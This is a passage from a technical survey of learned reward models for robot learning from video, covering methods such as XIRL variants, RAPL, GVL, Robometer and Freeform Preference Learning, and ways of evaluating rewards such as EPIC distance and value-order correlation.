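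Mattson and colleagues show that with a fixed g, this formula doesn't make reward mean closeness to the goal. If φ′(s) = φ(s) − g, the reward becomes −‖φ′(s)‖², which has no separate goal term. A network can learn φ′ as easily as φ, so XPrefs is just X-RLHF with a reward that cannot rise above zero. The upper limit matters little, because subtracting the same amount from every frame's reward doesn't change the comparison between two videos of equal length.

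Recalculating g as the encoder changes would keep the goal images relevant, but updating it every 1,000 steps made training unstable, with the loss jumping at each update. With a fixed g, training was stable and the resulting policies performed almost the same as X-RLHF's, even when g was set to zero.

Like RAPL, **XTriplets** first learns the encoder from ranked triplets. It then freezes the encoder and calculates the goal embedding, so the goal embedding no longer changes during training. The table shows how XTriplets differs from RAPL's simulated experiments.

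| | RAPL | XTriplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between videos | Optimal transport | Euclidean |
| Distances compared in the loss | Best to second-best, best to worst | Best to second-best, second-best to worst |
| Reward for a frame | Minus its share of the cost of matching an expert video | Minus its squared distance from the goal embedding |
| Examples of success | Ten expert videos | A set of goal images |
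| Bodies in the ranked videos | One | Three |
| Ranked triplets | 150 | Up to 128,000 |

The different loss may be a misprint, since the best video is the anchor in the paper's text, as it is in RAPL. But if the software used the printed formula, that could explain some of XTriplets' poor results. Suppose the best of three videos ends with three blocks in the zone, the second-best with one and the worst with none, and the distance between two videos is the difference in their block counts. The best video is 2 units from the second-best and 3 from the worst, so RAPL's formula gives a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. The second-best is 1 unit from the worst, so the printed formula gives 27% and a loss of 1.31, which would penalise an encoder for counting the blocks correctly.

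**XIRL-Buckets** keeps cycle-consistency but applies it only to videos of similar quality. A person rates each video once, for example from 1 to 5, and software groups videos with the same rating into a bucket. A video that ends with one block is then aligned only with videos that got about as far. However, the loss depends only on which videos share a bucket, not on which buckets are better, so the reward's direction comes entirely from the goal images.

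### The test on an unseen body

Mattson and colleagues used X-MAGICAL's sweeping task, with its three blocks and four bodies. To produce attempts of varying quality, they took policies trained on the true reward and gradually made their actions more random. They recorded 200 training videos and 400 test videos per body, divided evenly by the number of blocks pushed in, so only about a quarter should show complete success. They trained each reward function on videos of the gripper, short stick and long stick, then used it to train a policy for the medium stick, with five runs of 250,000 steps.

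A program with access to the true reward supplied all the judgements. It preferred the video with the higher average reward per step, not the higher total, because the long stick's videos are shorter. X-RLHF received 5,000 comparisons, which would take a person four to seven hours at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who watched clips of only a second or two. For XIRL-Buckets, the program sorted the videos into 18 buckets, a much finer scale than most people could use consistently.

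The table summarises the results, measured by the true reward collected during an attempt. The goal classifier is a baseline that learns to distinguish goal images from frames of the mixed videos.

| Method | Training videos | Judgements of quality | Result with the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | 600 successes | None | Best: quickly pushed in all three blocks |
| X-RLHF | 600 mixed | 5,000 comparisons | Well below XIRL on successes |
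| XIRL-Buckets | 600 mixed | About 600 ratings | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | 600 mixed | Up to 128,000 triplets | Poor |
| Goal classifier | 600 mixed | None | Poor |
| XIRL | 600 mixed | None | Worst: no block came close to the zone |

XIRL still had the known goal images when it trained on mixed videos, so its collapse must have come from the encoder. The paper inconsistently describes XTriplets' policies as similar to the goal classifier's in one place and far better in another. The first description fits better with the rest of the paper, where the researchers repeatedly call XTriplets' performance poor.

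No method that used mixed videos matched XIRL trained on the same number of successful videos. This suggests using the 600 ratings to discard the failures, then training XIRL on the 150 or so videos that remain. The experiments did not test this simpler approach. If it worked as well as XIRL-Buckets, the failed videos would have added nothing.

The new body, the medium stick, caused little difficulty. On the test videos, X-RLHF's reward ordered 83% to 84% of pairs correctly for the three bodies it had trained on, and 85% for the medium stick. XTriplets ordered only 55% correctly for the short stick, which it had trained on, and 67% for the medium stick. Its main problem was therefore learning from these videos rather than transferring to a new body. But the medium stick is an easy test of transfer, because its length lies between those of two training bodies and it moves in the same way.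 Zakka and colleagues also held out the gripper, which has a different shape and an extra action.

### The shapes of the learned rewards

Mattson and colleagues also plotted the rewards over a successful and a failed video. When XIRL had trained on successes, its reward rose throughout the successful video, even while the agent moved away from the zone to fetch another block. Policies trained on this reward did better than those trained on the true reward, which stays flat until a block reaches the zone.

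X-RLHF's reward looked more like the true one. It jumped when blocks entered the zone and gave little guidance between those jumps. Policies trained on it learned to push as many blocks as possible into the zone in a single sweep. The reward barely increased after the second block, so going back for the third earned almost nothing. The researchers suggest collecting more comparisons while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did.

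XIRL's reward from mixed videos also rose smoothly during the successful attempt. But it rose sharply at the end of the failed attempt, as one would expect if the encoder had learned to treat all endings alike. XTriplets gave fairly high rewards to frames in which the agent was making no progress.

### Comparing the results with RAPL's

Both groups found that cycle-consistency alone was not enough for their tasks, and that judgements of quality can produce a reward that works on a new body. But they got opposite results on how to use those judgements: ranked triplets worked well in RAPL's cross-body tests, where direct reward prediction rarely got above zero, but did poorly in the mixed-quality tests, where direct reward prediction was the best of the methods that learned from mixed videos.

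The results for direct reward prediction are fairly easy to reconcile. Tian and colleagues gave it 150 triplets, which yield at most 450 comparisons, whereas X-RLHF had more than ten times as many. RAPL is supposed to have an advantage when rankings are scarce. The variety of bodies probably also helped. If every ranked video shows a short stick, a network can fit the rankings partly by the stick's position or outline, which will mislead it when a gripper appears. Such clues are less reliable when the ranked videos show three different bodies.

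XTriplets could draw on more than 800 times as many triplets as RAPL, so a shortage of rankings can't explain its failure. Mattson and colleagues suspect either the mixed data or the Euclidean distance. Unlike optimal transport, Euclidean distance can't match moments that occur at different times. In Zakka and colleagues' demonstrations, the gripper took more than twice as long as the long stick.

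The way XTriplets calculates its final reward may also be part of the problem. RAPL uses the same distance between videos to train its encoder and to calculate its reward. XTriplets trains its encoder on distances between videos, but calculates its reward from the distance between a single frame and the goal. The rankings never directly corrected that second distance. In RAPL's tests, optimal transport failed with encoders that had not been trained on rankings. Together, the two sets of results suggest that RAPL may need both the rankings and optimal transport. Adding optimal transport to XTriplets would test this directly. Mattson and colleagues recommended trying it, but no published study appears to have done so.

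The sweeping task also doesn't test RAPL's main purpose. The task's true reward counts only blocks in the zone, so it doesn't matter whether the agent pushes them together or passes too close to something fragile. The results show that triplets can be a poor way to learn progress from mixed videos, but they provide little evidence about preferences such as keeping away from the espresso machine.

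### Work since 2024

Most later methods deal with either different bodies or failed attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XIPER, which deals with different bodies. It translates the agent's images into the visual style of the expert videos and rewards the agent when the result is likely under a video prediction model. The agent can differ from the expert in colour or shape, or be a real robot when the expert was simulated, but the videos must show experts.

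TimeRewarder, which learns from the order of frames, can also use videos of a different body. Liu and colleagues filmed people doing physical versions of three Meta-World tasks. Adding 20 of these videos to a single demonstration by the simulated robot improved the trained policies. The videos were demonstrations of the task, so the experiment did not test the effect of including failed attempts.

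Ayalew and colleagues did test failed demonstrations, but only after training the reward. They trained PROGRESSOR's reward on first-person kitchen videos from EPIC-KITCHENS, then used it to help physical robots learn from a few recorded demonstrations. The reward remained useful when half of those demonstrations were unsuccessful. This is easier than learning a measure of progress from the failures themselves, because the reward had already been trained on other videos.

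A video of a failed attempt may also begin with useful movements. In *Track-and-Complete* (2026), a humanoid robot learns from one video of a person failing at a task. The robot imitates the person's movements up to the point where they stop being useful. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, infers what the person was trying to achieve and generates a reward for completing the task from there.

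The quality of a demonstration can depend on which body has to learn from it. *X-Diffusion* (2025) treats human movements that a robot cannot physically perform as low-quality data, even if the person did the task perfectly. Its training adds noise to the movements and uses them only once the noise is strong enough to hide the differences between the bodies. Rankings can also be affected, because someone who ranks a video of a skilful hand above one of a clumsy gripper may be favouring a technique that the robot cannot use.

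Mixed quality and different bodies can also make each other worse as problems for learning. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained policies on recordings of 16 walking robots. As they added more poor attempts and more kinds of robot, the updates for different robots increasingly conflicted, so that an update that helped one hurt another. Grouping robots of similar shape reduced the conflict. XIRL-Buckets groups videos by quality instead, and a large collection might need both kinds of grouping.

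Mattson and colleagues suggested adding X-RLHF's reward to that of XIRL-Buckets because the shapes of the two rewards seemed to complement each other. Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, has since used a similar combination on a much larger scale. According to *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), it learns both from estimates of progress at each frame and from comparisons of successful, mediocre and failed attempts by many different robots.

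## General-purpose robot reward models trained on video and comparisons

Most of the methods so far learn a new reward for each task, and RAPL also needs new rankings from each owner. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) defines a reward as a function that encodes one user's preferences. In its mini-golf example, the user compares pairs of shots until the robot learns how much each of eight targets is worth to that user.

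Robotics researchers turned to *general-purpose reward models* mainly in 2025 and 2026. Such a model scores a video against a text instruction, so one network can be used for many different tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. Many of these methods fine-tune a vision-language model on robot videos. In principle, someone with a new task then only has to write an instruction such as "put the cups in the bin".

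Finding a training signal is difficult. The large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which later frames nearly always show more progress. A model can therefore do well in training by giving every video a rising score, even videos of failures.

### GVL: scoring shuffled frames

Models with no robot training have the same problem. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, showed robot videos to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked it what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the percentages tended to rise steadily whatever the video showed.

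Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles a video's frames before the model estimates progress, so the model has to judge each frame by what it shows rather than by its position. The prompt still identifies the first frame because many videos are just as plausible backwards, and the model could otherwise mistake putting a cup into a bin for taking it out. Adding a few videos with known completion percentages to the prompt improves the estimates, even when the examples show people instead of robots.

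GVL needs no additional training, so Ma and colleagues could try it on more than 300 real tasks. Shuffling the video frames stops the vision-language model from using their order to guess progress, but it gives the model no examples of failure. GVL therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining about failures such as dropped cups and missed handles.

### Making failures out of successes

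Later models do train on failures, many of them made from successful videos. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes them by playing part of a video backwards. In a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, for example, it might play frames 1 to 6 and then go back through 5, 4 and 3. The target for the progress reward rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3. If the gripper closes on the cup at frame 6, the reversed frames look like a robot letting go and backing away. *ReWiND* also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and sets the target to 0 for every frame.

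ReWiND can score a new task from its instruction, but it must first train on about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 other tasks in the robot's own scene. It also uses about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a physical two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success across five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person had to signal each success during practice.

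In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose grades after finding in simulation that policies trained much faster with a learned progress score than with a learned verdict of success or failure, and that five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

RoboReward creates synthetic failures from successful recordings in two ways. The first is to pair a video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. The second is to cut the video short. A vision-language model checks the grades and discards doubtful examples. The training data also include RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies that human evaluators scored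 for progress.

The table draws on the discussion of these sources by Liang, Lin and colleagues.

| Source of failures | What it can teach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewound video | The score should fall when the scene returns to an earlier stage | Real accidents, which run forwards: a dropped cup does not retrace its path |
| Clipped video | Unfinished work earns partial credit | Mistakes, since every frame comes from a good attempt |
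| Changed instruction | The score depends on the task requested | Small errors in the right task, such as a cup left beside the bin |
| Real failed attempt | What robots' mistakes look like, including clumsy or unsafe movements | Failures that the recorded robots never produced |

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward without some of these sources. The smaller of their two models was off by 0.85 grades on average across their benchmark. The error rose to 1.08 without clipped videos and to 1.45 without any synthetic failures, but on RoboArena's real attempts the error stayed at about 0.8 in all three cases.

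They conclude that a model needs synthetic failures in its training data to work across many robots. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the overall figures, because most of the benchmark outside RoboArena contains failures made by the same relabelling and clipping as those in the training data. People checked the benchmark labels, but a model trained on similar examples still has an advantage. On RoboArena, which contains real failures, training on synthetic failures showed no benefit, but this result covers only a type of robot whose real failures were already in the training data.

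None of this teaches a robot to avoid the espresso machine unless the instruction mentions it. A video of the detour never shows a cup beside the machine, so rewinding or clipping it cannot produce such a frame. Changing the instruction could help if the software paired a video of the straight route with "clear the table but keep away from the espresso machine" and gave that pairing a low score.

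### Robometer: progress, success and comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, added comparisons between whole videos. Robometer is built on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. It takes an instruction and one or two videos, reduced to eight frames each, and has three outputs:

- **Progress:** a number from 0 to 1 for each frame of the first video.
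- **Success:** an estimate, also for each frame, of whether the task is complete.
- **Preference:** a judgement of which video does the task better.

The progress and success estimates use only the frames up to the current one, so they can guide a robot while it works. The preference output compares two full videos, which are given the same number of frames to prevent the model from using length as a sign of quality.

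T-REX uses the Bradley-Terry formula to derive a preference from two videos' total rewards. Robometer predicts the preference separately, and a robot in training normally uses only the other two outputs. The comparisons therefore affect the robot's reward indirectly, by changing the network that all three outputs share. Training doesn't guarantee that the preferred video also gets the higher progress score. Even so, when Liang and colleagues tried a Bradley-Terry version of Robometer, its rewards were much worse at ranking attempts.

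The training collection, RBM-1M, has about 1.06 million entries from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Different camera views and subtasks can count as separate entries, so there are fewer recordings than entries. For example, 34,098 long recordings of one robot became 216,911 entries. About 140,000 entries (13%) come from datasets that mix successful and unsuccessful attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those entries are simulated.

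Robometer's comparisons required no new human rankings. The software makes them in three ways:

1. It pairs two attempts at the same task and prefers the successful one, or the one with the higher recorded progress score.
2. It pairs videos of different tasks and prefers the one that matches the instruction.
3. It pairs part of a successful video with a rewound version and prefers the original.

Comparing whole attempts lets a reward model learn from real failures. If a robot carries a cup halfway to the bin, drops it and picks it up again, it is hard to say how much progress each frame shows, but much easier to say that an attempt that put the cup in the bin was better. Comparisons also make it possible to use recordings that continue long after the task is finished, where treating the last frame as the moment of success would be misleading.

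Liang and colleagues measured what the comparisons add by testing how well different versions of the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons made only from successful videos raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation between reward and time in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. The comparisons mainly helped the model tell good attempts from bad ones, which it had learned poorly from progress labels alone.

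This improvement carried over to policy training. On two simulated tasks, policies learned fastest with the version trained on comparisons and failures. On a physical arm, the team used Robometer to fine-tune an existing policy, raising its success rate from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Robometer also detected when each attempt or stage was complete, so people only had to reset the scene.

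RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to grade finished attempts, and the test used the smaller of their two models. Each result also comes from only 20 attempts.

Robometer was also useful for learning from recordings. On two tasks with a mixture of good and poor demonstrations, policies trained on its rewards succeeded, on average, 2.4 times as often as those trained on the best alternative. RBM-1M did not include this type of robot.

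Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot measure contact forces and was not trained to recognise dangerous situations, and they suggest adding a separate safety output. Reducing a long video to eight frames is another weakness. The current frame is always included, so the model would see a cup beside the espresso machine as it passed, but that frame might no longer be among the eight by the end of the attempt.

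### Letting people name the criterion

Robometer's comparisons mostly concern whether a robot did the task. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparisons of how well the robot did it. A person watches two complete attempts, names criteria such as speed or hygiene, and picks the better attempt on each.

If the owner of the table-clearing robot ranked attempts separately on clearing and avoidance, they would no longer have to weigh leftover cups against near misses, as an overall ranking requires. An attempt that clears every cup but passes too close to the espresso machine would rank high on clearing and low on avoidance.

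Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) fine-tunes a vision-language model to score a video on a criterion given in words. For each criterion separately, it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the total scores of the two videos being compared. Because the criterion is text, the model can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean much the same thing.

The policy also receives the criteria and scores as text. During training, it learns to reproduce the recorded actions of each attempt, given that attempt's scores. Afterwards, a user can request high scores on chosen criteria. The reward can be learned from video, but training the policy this way requires recorded actions.

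In one task, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate. People compared 295 pairs of attempts and used 41 different labels for their criteria, making about 1,480 judgements. The resulting policy succeeded in 70% of attempts. A policy trained on a similar number of overall preferences, each from a separate pair, succeeded in 10%. Torne and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose between a robot that touches the toast with its gripper and one that uses the spatula but drops the toast.

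Across four physical tasks, FPL averaged 75%, compared with 34% for overall preferences and 37% for the best alternative, which imitated demonstrations and successful attempts. People named their own criteria only in the toast task, and the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three. Most of the evidence therefore supports judging criteria separately rather than letting people invent them.

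Separate criteria also let a policy combine behaviours. In recordings of a simulated task, a robot placed a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When the researchers requested both speed and the right peg, FPL took about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for a policy trained on a similar number of overall preferences. The same FPL policy switched to the left peg when they changed the requested scores.

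People watched each pair once and answered several questions about it, so an overall comparison took about 1.85 times as long as each judgement on a single criterion. Judging a pair on five criteria would still take about 2.7 times as long as comparing it overall. FPL also postpones the decision about trade-offs. If no attempt can be both fast and careful, the user still has to choose which scores to request.

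### Repairing labels that contradict each other

Grades and comparisons can contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a larger model, GPT-5 mini, grade robot videos from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. In about 20% of the pairs, the video that won the comparison had the lower grade. Training on both labels for these pairs would give a reward model conflicting signals about which video is better.

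The repair method POISE keeps the comparisons and changes the grades as little as possible. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, but the videos' grades, in that order, are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two grades are in the wrong order, so POISE replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

POISE gives comparisons priority over grades because comparisons agreed better with human experts in the team's tests. It removes every reversal from the training data, but it turns some of them into ties. In the example, the third video won its comparison with the second but now has the same grade. Labels that agree can still be wrong. If the larger model misses the espresso machine in both its grades and its comparisons, POISE finds no contradiction.

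Even after training, the model's grades and comparisons of new videos agreed in only 72% of cases, compared with 57% for the smaller RoboReward model.

### Whose preferences does a shared model represent?

In Robometer, the "preferred" video is usually just the one that completed the instructed task. What counted as completion depended on the operators who recorded demonstrations, RoboArena's evaluators, the rules of several simulators and a vision-language model that labelled one dataset. Liang and colleagues also watched ten recordings from each source to decide when its tasks were typically finished. The preferences therefore reflect a rough consensus about whether a robot did what it was told, and contain little information about how any particular owner wants the task done.

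Collecting more human preferences would not solve this if the model scored each route the same way for everyone. Suppose 70% of people prefer the straight route because it is faster, and 30% prefer the detour because they own an espresso machine. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to all their answers would score the straight route 0.85 higher, since exp(0.85) is about 70/30. A robot trained to maximise that reward would take the straight route in every kitchen, including the kitchens of the 30% who prefer the detour.

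The owner could mention the machine in the instruction, but this works only if the model has learned to penalise breaking such a condition. The owner must also think of the condition beforehand, and people often notice what they dislike only when they see it. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that in tests on a real robot, learned reward models gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

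FPL handles disagreement better because users can request different scores from the same policy. But people may also disagree about what a criterion means. In the FPL table-setting task, Torne and colleagues defined the most formal arrangement as one with the small plate to the left of the large one. Someone with different table-setting customs could ask for less formality, but could not change what "formal" meant without supplying new comparisons.

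A reward fitted to one user has the opposite strengths. RAPL learned where to hold a bag of chips from 20 of one user's rankings, but those rankings would not help it judge whether a drawer was open. A sensible combination would use a shared model to judge whether the robot completed the task and a few personal rankings to judge how it did so. This is practical to try because Robometer can be fine-tuned on a single graphics processor. However, the published fine-tuning test used about 11,000 recordings of robot successes and failures, so it does not show whether a few dozen rankings from one person would be enough.

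## Testing a reward on recorded behaviour

Researchers can test a learned reward on videos they already have, or they can train a policy on it and watch what the robot does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that the second test can mislead, because training may fail even though the reward is right, or succeed even though it is wrong. Suppose the owner prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second. The robot still goes to A, and the mistake shows up only when A becomes unreachable and the robot chooses C.

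Four checks need no training, and they can give conflicting results for the same reward. Suppose the learned reward for the table-clearing robot gives credit for getting the object to the bin but lacks the penalty for passing close to the espresso machine.

| Video | True reward at each step | Learned reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Straight route | −4, −3, 0 | −2, −1, 0 |
| Detour | −3, −2, −1, 0 | −3, −2, −1, 0 |

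Two of the checks give this reward a perfect score.

| Check | What it requires | Result for this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation within each video | The true reward | 1, perfect |
| Value-order correlation | Videos of successful attempts | 1, perfect |
| EPIC distance | The true reward and varied behaviour | 0.33, where 0 is perfect |
| Accuracy on human comparisons | People's judgements of pairs of videos | Wrong about this pair |

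### Correlation with a known reward

Spearman's correlation, which Tian and colleagues used to test RAPL in simulation, depends only on how a reward orders a video's frames. On the straight route, the true and learned rewards both rise at every step, so the missing penalty doesn't affect the correlation. Potential shaping can also lower the correlation by changing which frames score highest, without changing the best behaviour.

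One can instead compare the total rewards of whole attempts, as Brown and colleagues did when they plotted T-REX's predicted returns against the true ones. This would catch the missing penalty, because the learned reward gives the straight route −3 and the detour −6, whereas the true totals are −7 and −6. But shaping affects totals too, unless all attempts start and end in the same places. Shaping by distance adds 3 to the total of an attempt that starts three units from the bin, but only 1 if it starts one unit away. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between rewards by their totals in a test where a point moves along a line from random starting positions. Two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

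### EPIC: removing the shaping first

Gleave and colleagues' own measure, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), removes potential shaping before it compares two rewards. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses a version for rewards that do not depend on actions, which suits video. For a step from state s to state s′, it replaces the reward R with a *canonical* reward:

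canonical reward = R(s, s′) + γ × A(s′) − A(s) − γ × M

Here A(s) is the average reward for jumping from s to a randomly chosen state, and M is the average of A over all states. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. It also lowers A(s) by Φ(s) and A(s′) by Φ(s′), apart from a constant that is the same for every state. The second and third terms therefore cancel the shaping, and the last term cancels the leftover constants.

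Suppose an object can be 2, 1 or 0 units from the bin, all three positions are equally likely, and γ is 1. A plain reward gives 1 for any step that ends in the bin and 0 otherwise. A shaped version adds the reduction in distance. For the step from 2 to 1, the plain reward is 0 and the shaped reward is 1. Under the plain reward, a random jump from any position earns 1/3 on average, so M is 1/3 and the step's canonical reward is 0 + 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3. Under the shaped reward, a random jump earns 1/3 on average from position 1 and 4/3 from position 2, while M is still 1/3. The step's canonical reward is 1 + 1/3 − 4/3 − 1/3, which is also −1/3.

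EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ (rho) between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps. Pearson's correlation takes account of the sizes of the numbers as well as their order, but it does not change if one reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. The final distance is

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls EPIC a pseudometric because two different functions can be at distance 0, which a true metric does not allow.

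EPIC does not remove a penalty for being near the espresso machine, because such a penalty is not potential shaping. Both rewards in the example score one frame at a time, so the canonical step only rescales the scores and subtracts a constant. The correlation between the two rewards over the seven frames is 0.79, which gives the distance of 0.33.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits how much true reward a robot can lose by following the learned reward perfectly, even if objects respond differently to its actions. The limit is informative only when the distance is very small. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the typical size of the reward, while the rewards of a whole attempt add up to only about 100 times that size. The limit also requires the sample to cover the steps that the trained robot will take.

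Mirage, a reward designed for a maze, shows how much the choice of recordings matters. It matched the true reward except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. On recordings of an expert, who never went near that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was almost exactly 0. On recordings of random movement it was 0.02, and on a mixture of the two it was 0.40. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for those trained on the true reward. Successful demonstrations alone are therefore a poor test set for any of these checks.

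Another problem with EPIC, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that its random jumps require scores for steps unlike any in the reward's training data, and that these scores are inaccurate. For example, VIP would have to score a jump from a full table to an empty one.

### Value-order correlation

Nobody knows the true reward for most real videos. Earlier work had relied on looking at the reward curves of a few videos. Ma, Hejna and colleagues wanted to test GVL on hundreds of real tasks, and training a policy for each would have been impractical, so they turned the visual check into a number. Their measure, *value-order correlation* (VOC), is the rank correlation between a video's predicted values and the time order of its frames. If a model estimates 10%, 30%, 20% and 90% completion for four successive frames, only the middle two are in the wrong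 order and the VOC is 0.8.

Later frames in an expert's video should generally score higher, so a good model should produce a high VOC. Repeated tries and backward steps should lower the VOC of a poor attempt. Ma, Hejna and colleagues found some evidence that VOC is useful for training. They used GVL's scores to weight the actions in demonstrations of seven physical tasks. The resulting policies did as well as plain imitation or better in the five tasks where VOC was at least 0.43, and worse in the two where it was below 0.2, though each policy had only ten attempts per task.

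A low VOC may also be due to the videos. GVL averaged −0.01 on DROID, where many cameras had a poor view of the robot or the objects. In tasks such as wiping and stirring, the same scene recurs, so there is no single correct order. A high VOC can also mislead, since GVL's VOC was high for both successes and failures when the frames were not shuffled.

### Three reward models against human judges

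Testing a learned reward against human comparisons does not require knowing the true reward or assuming that later moments in a recording are better than earlier ones. The usual measure is the share of pairs that the learned reward ranks in the same order as the person did. Guessing would get about 50%. This measure tests the total score for each recording, but not whether the learned reward assigns reward at the right moments.

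In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), who had all worked on RAPL, applied this check to three general-purpose models: ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5 as its vision-language model, and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned on estimates of progress. The videos came from RoboArena, where an evaluator chooses a task and runs several unidentified policies on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator gives each attempt a score from 0 to 100 and explains in writing why one attempt was better than another. The researchers totalled each model's rewards for each attempt and compared the resulting ranking with the evaluator's.

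The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

The models gave too much reward to attempts that looked like progress. In one test on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. In another video, GVL's and ReWiND's rewards kept rising while a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some beside the plate. Naming the bowl in the lid instruction didn't prevent the high rewards, so adding "keep away from the espresso machine" to an instruction may also achieve little with these models.

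The accuracy figures have some uncertainty. Any difference between two human scores, however small, counted as a preference. Adding up rewards can also favour a longer video or one that waits after finishing, so some errors may come from the addition rather than the models. Human disagreement also limits accuracy. If two evaluators disagreed on 25% of pairs, the rate that Rajaram and colleagues cite for human labellers, no reward could match a single evaluator on more than about 85% of them. None of this easily explains why accuracy was so much lower for using tools than for picking up objects.

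### The case for recording bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy blame the training data, which contains few real failures. They tested this by adding examples of failures to GVL's prompt, which requires no retraining. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where a missed grasp is easy to see, but did not help with tool use.

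Tool use and pouring improved by about 10% when the examples also included a reward for every frame. No human had provided these rewards, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept the scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. They then used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. These examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller for a task with no recorded failures.

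Tian, Wu and Bajcsy want laboratories and companies to release the failure data they now discard. Language models can easily generate bad examples as text, but a robot has to carry out each failure physically. The researchers mainly propose keeping failures that happen anyway during testing and operation, and supplementing these with simulated ones.

GVL improved when it was given examples of robots failing at the task in question, which suggests that the many accidents vision-language models have already trained on from the internet are not enough. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that having a reward model estimate its own uncertainty is not an easy substitute for failure data, because it is very hard to calibrate how often a model wrongly accepts failures if the calibration data contain only successes.

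A harder objection is that video doesn't record information such as force and touch. One reply is that people judge these attempts accurately without feeling the forces. But RoboArena's evaluators run the robots, so they may see things the video doesn't show. To tell whether a reward model judged badly or the video showed too little, we would need videos labelled with both how well the robot did and whether the footage shows it.

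### RRM-Bench-1K: separating progress from its usual signs

Liang, Lin and colleagues built such a collection, RRM-Bench-1K, which they released in November 2026 with their survey of robotic reward models. It has 1,117 videos of 52 tasks on five types of robot, from up to three cameras. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. The benchmark has four *contrast suites*, each of which separates success from something that usually accompanies it:

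- **Action and effect:** the robot makes the right movement without the result, such as pressing a switch that does not flip.
- **Constraints:** the robot handles an object well but chooses the wrong object, destination or order.
- **Persistence and reversal:** the robot achieves something and then undoes it.
- **Visibility:** a camera misses the part of the scene that shows whether the robot succeeded.

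Annotators divided each instruction into conditions and marked when the robot met or stopped meeting each one. Software turned these marks into a score over time that falls when the robot stops meeting a condition. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over. Its score drops to 0, whereas a count of completed actions would have ended at 0.25.

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general vision-language models. They checked at one-second intervals whether each evaluator's score rose or fell when the label did. Since 90% of the label changes were rises, they reported separately how well the evaluators detected setbacks. They measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted setbacks that were real with the share of real setbacks that the evaluator detected.

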